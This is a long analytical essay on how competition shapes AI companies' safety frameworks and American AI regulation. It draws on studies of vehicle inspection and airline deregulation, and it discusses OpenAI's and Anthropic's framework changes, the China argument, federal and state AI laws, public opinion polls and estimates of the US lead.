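AI companies write many of their own safety rules. Several of the largest have published a safety framework, which sets out what the company will test and what safeguards it needs before it continues developing or releases a model. A company can usually change its framework without anyone else's permission. If a competitor is about to release a better model, the company may shorten its tests or make exceptions to its rules. It may also lobby for laws that suit its business, or hire an auditor who is unlikely to report problems.

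AI companies have published safety frameworks only since 2023, and they do much of their testing in private. Economists have better data on older industries where competition gives firms a reason to be less careful.

### Car inspections in New York and Chile

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price of a test, but a garage can still attract drivers by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Garages want to keep drivers because repairs bring in far more money than tests.

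Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million car tests carried out by more than 11,000 garages and other stations between 2007 and 2010, and counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles. One more rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, from an average of 93 per cent. Since only 7 per cent of cars fail, stations with one more rival passed about one in every 100 cars that they should have failed. The effect was slightly larger when the researchers compared cars of the same model, age and mileage in the same area.

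The 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient. This suggests that other stations in crowded areas passed more cars because they were competing for customers, not for some other reason such as learning tricks from their neighbours. For cars from before 2001, each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points. Competition had almost no effect on newer cars, for which the rules made cheating harder.

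The effect in New York may be small because most stations there already had competitors. In Chile, the government decides how many firms can inspect cars in each area, and about half of the areas have only one. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles and found that when the government let in a new competitor, the pass rate at existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part alone rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so these firms rejected about half as many polluting cars as before.

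The change was largest where one firm had previously had no competitors, and further competitors made little difference. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms already competed, they found almost no effect. Comparing competitive markets with slightly more competitive ones can therefore miss most of the damage.

Air pollution rose by about 20 per cent near monitoring stations in areas with a new competitor, but road accidents did not increase. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers notice bad brakes and repair them or drive more carefully, even if the car has passed inspection. Drivers have much less reason to fix an exhaust that mostly harms other people. AI companies' customers may likewise notice if a model makes mistakes in their accounts, but they have little reason to pay for safeguards that stop someone else from using it to make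 a weapon.

The garages most resemble the outside auditors whom AI companies agreed to hire under the White House accord. If companies can choose their auditors, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. Barahona and colleagues propose giving each area to one inspection firm or assigning each driver to a station. A government could similarly assign auditors to AI companies, which would remove the auditors' reason to please the companies.

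### Airlines after deregulation

In 1978 Congress ended federal control of American air fares and routes, and many people feared that airlines would cut spending on maintenance and training. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating profit margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, its expected accident rate the next year was 7.4 per cent lower. Rose found the same pattern when comparing an airline's good and bad years, so better managers at some airlines did not fully explain it. The pattern seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in the study, with no clear effect among the largest.

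This result suggests that competition could reduce safety if it reduces profits. But Rose found no increase in accident risk after deregulation. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, published a study of deaths on domestic flights from 1972 to 1986 that reached a similar result. The researchers had expected deregulation to cause more deaths, but their data did not support this.

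Later research weakly suggests the opposite. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*, found fewer accidents and serious incidents in the United States when a few airlines had more of the market, but the result was not statistically significant. The evidence on costs was stronger. Accidents rose by 8 to 9 per cent after a 10 per cent rise in fuel prices. Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, used American data from 1995 to 2018 and also linked less competition to better safety, suggesting that airlines spent some of their extra profit on safety.

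*Flying safe*, by Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, describes a 2013 study by Peter Madsen which found that airlines took more risks when they were close to their profit targets than when they were far above or below them. An airline that can just reach its target by postponing maintenance has a clear reason to do so. *Flying safe* also reports its own study of seventy countries, which found that airlines were safer where laws were stricter and governments enforced them more firmly.

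Public safety rules are probably a large part of why airline deregulation did less harm than people feared. Congress let airlines compete on price but kept the Federal Aviation Administration, which continued to set safety standards and inspect airlines. Airlines also had their own reasons to be careful, because a crash is hard to hide and frightens customers. AI companies compete under much weaker public rules, and the people harmed by a dangerous model may never have been its customers. The airline evidence is therefore much less reassuring about competition between companies that write their own safety rules than about competition under a strong regulator.

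### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's safety framework, as described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three main dangers: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself. A model reaches "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. If a model could open new routes to severe harm, it reaches "Critical" capability, and OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

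The April 2025 update added an exception under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

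The case for the exception is that a safeguard does less good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's model tells anyone who asks how to make a certain poison, OpenAI's refusal prevents little harm, while its restrictions may still inconvenience honest chemists. The same argument weakened the case for American limits on encryption exports.

But a second dangerous model can still add to the danger by reaching more people, being easier to use, or making fewer mistakes in its instructions. OpenAI would have to estimate this extra risk while losing customers to the less careful rival, which would make it harder to be impartial. Its executives would make the decision, with advice from a committee of the company's own safety leaders.

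OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits the exception, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum level of protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 20 per cent, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards considerably and still be more protective. The least careful company at the frontier could then influence everyone's standards, much as the first lenient garage in a Chilean town affected the others.

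Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception for rivals and of OpenAI's decision to remove the risks of AI persuasion from the framework. Critics feared that OpenAI would no longer have to test whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as limits on the use of its products in political campaigns. It said it made the change because the framework should focus on sudden or irreversible severe harms, so this decision shows less sign of competitive pressure than the exception does.

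Companies in a hurry may cut testing time first. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI says it changed how it tests because it now improves models more often and needs automated tests that can keep up, alongside slower expert reviews. Automation could make a short review as good as a longer one at finding known dangers. But automated tests are less likely to find dangers that nobody thought to test for, and a company that releases models more often because its rivals do has less time to look for them.

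### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors continued development.

The race models provide an argument for this decision, since a company that pauses alone may only fall behind less careful competitors. Anthropic has long justified building frontier AI partly by arguing that careful companies should be among the leaders, and it would lose its place among them if it paused for long.

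A promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. A company that is far ahead, or has no dangerous model ready, can keep the promise without giving up much. If the promise no longer applies once competitors are close, governments and the public cannot rely on it when they most need it. Anthropic may have been right that it would not have kept its old promise under pressure. In that case, dropping the promise was more honest than leaving it in place, but the framework would also have offered less protection than people thought.

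In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the February decision. By their count, more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

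The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably objected for different reasons. A safety researcher may want Anthropic to stop, while someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated may dislike its warnings. A company can also sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to be the only one that does, which weakens the accusation of inconsistency. But Anthropic's participation intensifies the race for other companies, and each of them can defend its own participation with the same argument.

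### Whether a careful company raises standards

Anthropic's leaders have argued that competition can also produce a "race to the top". If one company adopts a good safety practice, its customers, employees and regulators may ask why others have not, and the others may copy it. The California effect is similar, except that a government requires the higher standard.

The early spread of safety frameworks fits this idea. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish frameworks. Because governments were also pressing for frameworks, it is hard to tell how much of the spread was due to Anthropic's example.

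Later changes fit the idea less well. Companies kept publishing documents and test results but weakened some of the promises that could stop or delay a release. OpenAI's 2025 update added reports on how well safeguards work, which help outsiders judge a release, but also the exception for rivals, which could make a release easier. Competition threatens pauses much more than reports, because a report takes some staff time while a company that pauses could lose its lead.

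Good practices can also last if legislators turn them into law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that some of its practices went beyond the law, though it can still change those. The companies' early frameworks may have made such laws easier to write, because legislators could see what developers were already able to do. If so, a careful company can raise standards for everyone, but it needs a government to keep them from falling.

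New entrants also make a race to the top harder. In New York, emissions-testing stations in their first year responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established stations did. The new stations had few loyal customers and could not offer a lower price, and many soon closed. A new AI company may have equally little to lose, though it can compete on price. Its owners may also care more about catching up than about a reputation for safety it has not yet earned.

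### Why companies ask for a joint slowdown

Much of the demand for common rules now comes from the competing companies. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI development might speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), an internet policy research group.

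The employees did not ask their employers to stop immediately, because competitors, some of them abroad, could carry on. In the same month, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest model that anyone could download.

The Internet Governance Project calls this position incoherent. A global slowdown needs China's cooperation, but Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips and accuses Chinese firms of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. China is less likely to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back, but the two aims are not contradictory. The United States restricted exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons, and a company with a larger lead can more easily wait while governments negotiate.

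*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that by September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were also calling to slow or "pace" the frontier. President Trump dismissed the new safety warnings. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, told the companies to slow themselves down, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, agreed that they did not need Congress for that.

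In Li Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, though Sacks is right that nothing prevents a company from slowing down. Competition law is an obstacle to a private agreement because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have a practical reason to involve a government.

The largest AI companies may also have a selfish motive for their warnings. Basu reports that some of Trump's allies see the warnings as an attempt to obtain rules that protect these companies from competitors. A slowdown could preserve the position of whoever was ahead when it began. Safety concerns and business interests can also coincide in lobbying over freely downloadable models. In July 2026, amid talk in Washington of banning such models, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions,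 and more than 100 companies signed it. Anthropic, which sells access to its models and does not let people download them, did not sign. Its concerns about misuse may be sincere, but a ban would also remove some of its cheapest competitors.

Companies could reduce the suspicion that they want only favourable rules by saying publicly how much they would slow down if certain rivals did the same, and letting outsiders check. The promise would bind a company only if those rivals joined, so a company that meant it would risk little. Once the rivals had joined, refusing to slow down would be harder, even for a company that wanted only favourable rules.

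Many specialists share the companies' concern about competition. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and organisations added no new safeguards. They rated its expected severity as high as that of dangerous AI capabilities. Assuming practical safeguards, they gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and competition was not among them. These figures are opinions rather than measurements, but they suggest that experts think people can reduce the pressure to race.

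### A limit on how capable models may become

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more specific agreement. Laboratories would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

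The 2025 exception allows OpenAI to lower its safety requirements when a rival is careless. The 2026 proposal would instead make every laboratory meet the same requirements, so none could gain by being careless.

An agreement like this needs a measure that every company can apply. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Before seeing each word in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct words. If those probabilities were 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean would be the square root of 1/16, or 1/4, and the perplexity would be 4, as if the model were choosing between four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the agreement would set a minimum that no company could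 go below without proving that its model was safe.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. This training can make a model much better at, for example, writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to the limit could therefore keep making its models more powerful without the gains showing up in perplexity.

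A limit on computing power or on performance across a range of tasks might be harder to avoid, though companies could try to game those too. In New York, competition had little effect on results for cars whose tests were hard to manipulate, so whether a joint limit works could depend on what it measures. Someone would also have to check unreleased models that companies use internally. If each company reported only its own figures, its rivals would have to trust it when it had the most to gain by exceeding the limit first.

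## How the China argument has shaped American AI law

A shared limit on AI development would need governments to enforce it. In Washington, opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would slow American companies and let China overtake them. Since January 2025 they have used this China argument against a presidential order, state laws and a voluntary testing scheme, with very different results.

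### Biden's order and its replacement

President Biden issued his main order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), in October 2023. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that it required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the national policy and told officials to undo earlier measures that hindered it.

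On the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, said that R1 proved Trump right and that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

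R1 cannot explain the decision to revoke the order, because Trump had promised to do so long before R1's release. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans pledged to repeal the order for hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". The pledge did not mention China. In this case, politicians used the China argument mainly to defend something they already wanted to do. Revoking the order still weakened public-safety oversight, because it ended the order's reporting duty.

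### Attempts to override state laws

Congress had passed few laws on AI, so states were writing many of the rules. Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, said fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. The American Edge Project, a policy group that Meta funds, warned that a "patchwork" of state laws would let China surge ahead.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
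|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The House passed it and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | A new ban, which Republican leaders hoped to add to the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Presidential order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court | In force |
| June 2026 | Three-year preemption of some state laws, in a draft by members of both parties | Not passed |

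In the Senate, the ten-year ban failed largely because members of Trump's own party objected. Republican governors defended their states' right to make laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, abandoned a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years. The opposition was smaller than the final count suggests, because supporters such as Ted Cruz voted to remove the ban once they knew they had lost.

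The China argument also supports preemption less well than it seems to. Replacing fifty sets of state rules with one national set might help companies move faster, but the national rules could still be strict. The 2025 ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with national ones.

Later proposals to preempt state AI laws offered more in return. That autumn, Republicans again tried to stop states from enforcing their laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The 2026 draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would preempt state laws for three years but also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group still thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan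 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

The president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the December 2025 order relied on lawsuits. The American law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Colorado law covers algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring. It has little to do with who builds the most capable model, so fear of China is a poor explanation for challenging it. Many Republicans dislike such laws for other reasons.

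### The testing order that Trump cancelled

In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting and warned them about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic had decided not to release it to the public and had shared it with the government and a small group of companies. Citing national security, the White House then stopped Anthropic from sharing it with more companies, according to Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

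Officials spent weeks drafting an order to deal with such models more generally. Developers could give their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary, and the text ruled out compulsory licensing.

Agencies fought over who would test the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, already tested models that companies volunteered, but its experts did not necessarily have access to classified information. The intelligence agencies wanted the job too. Trump's advisers also disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, compared the plan to approving new medicines, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media.

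Anthropic, OpenAI and part of Trump's political base supported the order. That week, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter urging the president to go further and require government approval of powerful models before release.

On 21 May, Trump cancelled the signing of the AI order hours before the ceremony, while some invited executives were on their way. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*.

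Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings on the order, where he reportedly said he would not oppose it. The night before the signing, he objected that a later government could make the voluntary reviews mandatory. The next morning he called Trump and warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. The news site Semafor reported that Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also helped persuade the White House. Musk and Meta deny this, saying the two men spoke to Trump only after he had decided.

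China plays a smaller part in other accounts. Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". In Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), some sources said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

### The version he signed

Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) shows that its wording was close to the May draft, but the government's early access to models fell from 90 days to 30. In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), those 30 days come before a developer shares a model with "trusted partners", such as companies that protect power grids or banks. Partners get a model before the public does, so officials may have more than 30 days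 before a general release.

The order sets up the following process:

- The NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building is covered.
- If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners receive it.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

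The revisions help show why Trump cancelled the first version. Absent executives would explain a delay but not a shorter testing period. A general dislike of regulation would not explain why he signed nearly the same text twelve days later. The worry about speed fits the 30-day limit best, though companies had already been lobbying for a 14-day limit and might have won a shorter period without mentioning China.

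Sean Cooksey, a former lawyer for Vice President Vance, called the change a minor win for the industry in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. He wrote that Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war". That seems right about the order's text, since the China argument shortened the tests by two-thirds but did not remove them. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that by 4 August the government was meeting companies to discuss a finished testing framework.

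The order gives the public limited protection. It covers cyberattacks but not, for example, help with biological weapons, and officials cannot use it to block a release. Because the tests are classified, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the NSA sets the threshold sensibly. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, feared instead that officials would use a nominally voluntary scheme to control companies. Both could be right, since a developer that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse and the public cannot insist on a test.

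### Congress and the call for a slowdown

By September the leaders of several large AI companies were asking to slow development of the most advanced AI. Trump answered on a visit to Ireland that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen, and added, "Whoever wins AI wins." Basu reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was more open to rules but rejected an emergency moratorium. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the companies to meet first.

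By then, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence that carried prison sentences of up to 20 years. Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, worked on a narrower plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found legislators more willing to regulate than before but unlikely to do it quickly.

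Not everyone who fears China opposes regulation. In August, Senate Democrats used the China argument against the administration, blaming its unpredictable governance for the danger from cheap Chinese AI. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said in September that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that AI development must slow down.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think this could bring a national standard and tougher oversight. But Trump can veto bills, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto threat to favour light rules, an outcome he welcomes.

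The new majorities can hold hearings and demand documents from companies and agencies without the president's signature. Democratic accountability may therefore increase sooner than public-safety oversight. For example, a committee could discover that the NSA had tested a dangerous model and let it pass, but there might still be no law to stop the next one.

### Rules that passed anyway

California tried twice to regulate frontier models. The first bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing before release and let the state sue developers whose models caused severe harm. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

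A year later Newsom signed a different bill, SB 53. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

China looked like a closer competitor when Newsom signed SB 53 than when he vetoed SB 1047, because DeepSeek had released R1 in between. This suggests that the content of the bills mattered more to his decisions than the strength of Chinese competition. SB 53 required reports, which delay a release much less than the tests in SB 1047 could have. Anthropic, which already published a framework, endorsed SB 53. The China argument may still have had an indirect effect if the veto and the campaign before it persuaded legislators to ask for less.

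Congress also passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. The law criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Trump signed it a few months after revoking Biden's order. The victims of these images were easy to identify, many of them schoolgirls, and nobody could plausibly argue that banning the images would make the country less competitive with China.

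The June testing order had a different advantage because its supporters could also appeal to national security. A model that can break into banks is dangerous whoever builds it, and the order describes protection against cyberattacks as part of American dominance in AI. Rules have therefore done better when they take little of developers' time, protect people whom voters can picture, or make the country safer from its enemies. A compulsory test that could delay a release to prevent an accident has none of these advantages unless such an accident has already happened.

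### Who makes the argument

American technology companies began using the China argument soon after China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data, Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make Americans "fall behind Chinese competitors".

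Transformer, an online publication about AI, found more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's 2025 submission to the government. OpenAI cited competition with China to support each of its requests, which included faster construction of data centres and looser copyright limits on training data. Transformer also reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

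Companies and investors have also put money behind the argument. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI, and opposes policies that would help China become dominant. Meta set up two super PACs and, through the American Edge Project, paid for television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China.

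Companies draw opposite conclusions from the same fear of China. Nvidia, which sells chips, says the United States will win by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter export controls. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Tarun Chhabra said that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up, and he criticised Biden for acting too slowly (Chhabra, 2025). Each conclusion suits the company that holds it, so fear of China seems to affect how companies argue more than which policies they support.

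Self-interest does not explain everything. OpenAI used the China argument in 2025 and still supported the testing order in 2026. Transformer also has a stake in the dispute, because its main funder is a foundation that pays for work on catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The quotations and sums it reports are good evidence of what companies said and spent, but weaker evidence of what they believed.

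### The case that Sacks makes

Sacks has investments in technology companies, including Meta and xAI, but his argument is coherent. In June 2026 he put the American lead over China at only six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). A 90-day wait for every new model would equal a third to a half of that lead, and a 30-day wait would equal a ninth to a sixth. These are upper limits on the loss, because a developer can work on its next model while officials test the last one.

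Sacks accepted that Mythos was dangerous and that the country needed defences against such models. But he thought government approval would solve "a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and others were already keeping these models from the public. He expected a new testing office to become permanent and gain more powers, whatever the first order said.

He has some support on that point from Higgs's history of crisis powers. His claim that companies already restrain themselves is weaker, because it relies on every developer continuing to do so under competition. By May, OpenAI was sharing a model almost as capable as Mythos with a wider group of partners. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, disputes the comparison with China, pointing out that Beijing tests models far more heavily than Trump's order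 would.

### What Americans think

The 2019 survey experiment *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* tested the political effect of the China argument. All participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race would lead to a catastrophic war, and the third quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

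Participants then said how strongly they agreed that the country should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the race, and that it should work with China to avoid the dangers, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. The article about staying ahead of China hardly changed their answers, perhaps because everyone had already read about an arms race. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. The questions were about weapons and cooperation, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety rules at home.

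More recent surveys have asked about AI in general. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked how much American leadership matters. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a poll in which the firm Change Research instead made voters choose between leadership and stricter rules.

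| Survey | People asked | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2,000 Americans, spring 2025 | How important is it, from 0 to 10, that the US leads the world in developing and using AI? | 37% answered 10, and 72% answered 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | How important is it that the US is the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
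| Change Research | 2,299 registered voters, March 2025 | Stricter rules at home, even if American companies become less competitive? | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Change Research | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China? | A majority chose stricter rules |

Most voters in the March 2025 Change Research survey wanted to keep the American lead in AI and slow China down, but they chose stricter rules when they had to pick one. RAND concluded that Americans see AI as a race the country must win, but people can call many things important when a question doesn't make them choose.

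A forced choice has its own weakness because people can give the same answer for different reasons. One voter who chooses stricter rules may be willing to lose the AI lead for the sake of safety, another may think the rules would not endanger the lead, and a third may believe the United States has already lost it. Pew found that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12 per cent thought the United States was.

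The questions also leave out how strict the rules would be and how far the country would fall behind. A voter might accept a month's delay to test for cyberattacks but refuse a two-year pause. Asking about specific rules partly solves this problem. In a May 2026 poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, 79 per cent wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security. But the poll did not mention the possible drawbacks of testing.

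None of these surveys measures how much people care about AI compared with other issues. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith note that AI was rarely the main subject of the 2026 campaign. A president can resist a rule that most voters support if few of them will base their vote on it, especially when the companies that oppose it are following it closely.

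## Whether regulation costs a country its lead

Change Research's poll made voters choose between stricter rules and the American lead over China, as if the country could not have both. Abiri thinks it can. In Abiri's analysis, the case for giving up safety rules to win the race depends on three premises, all of which have to be true:

- A lead lasts, so a short burst of speed gives a country an advantage that rivals cannot quickly erase.
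- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
- Reaching the frontier first helps national security more than hasty, lightly supervised releases harm it.

All three are matters of degree. A lead of ten years might justify sacrifices that a lead of three months would not.

### How long the American lead lasts

There are good reasons to expect a lead to last. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, export controls keep the best chips from Chinese developers, and customers who have built one company's model into their software are slow to switch. A lead could even grow if AI models speed up the research that produces the next models.

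Abiri replies that rivals have caught up quickly despite these obstacles. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and about twelve times as much private investment in AI in 2024. But many developers publish their models, researchers change jobs, and the cost of running a model fell 280-fold in about two years. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent in March 2026 and called it "effectively closed".

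Scores like these can understate a lead, because the gap shrinks as both models approach full marks, even if one is much better at harder work. A more useful measure is how long ago the leading country first had a model as good as its rival's best today.

CAISI (2026) estimated the American lead in AI by comparing the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. It used the models' results on a set of tasks to estimate both each model's ability and each task's difficulty. By this measure, V4 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so CAISI put the lead at about eight months.

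V4 seemed only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. Developers can choose tests that flatter their models, and questions from public tests can end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found that downloadable models, many of them Chinese, were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points to independent measurements in which the gap is steady, not widening. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its eight-month figure more credible.

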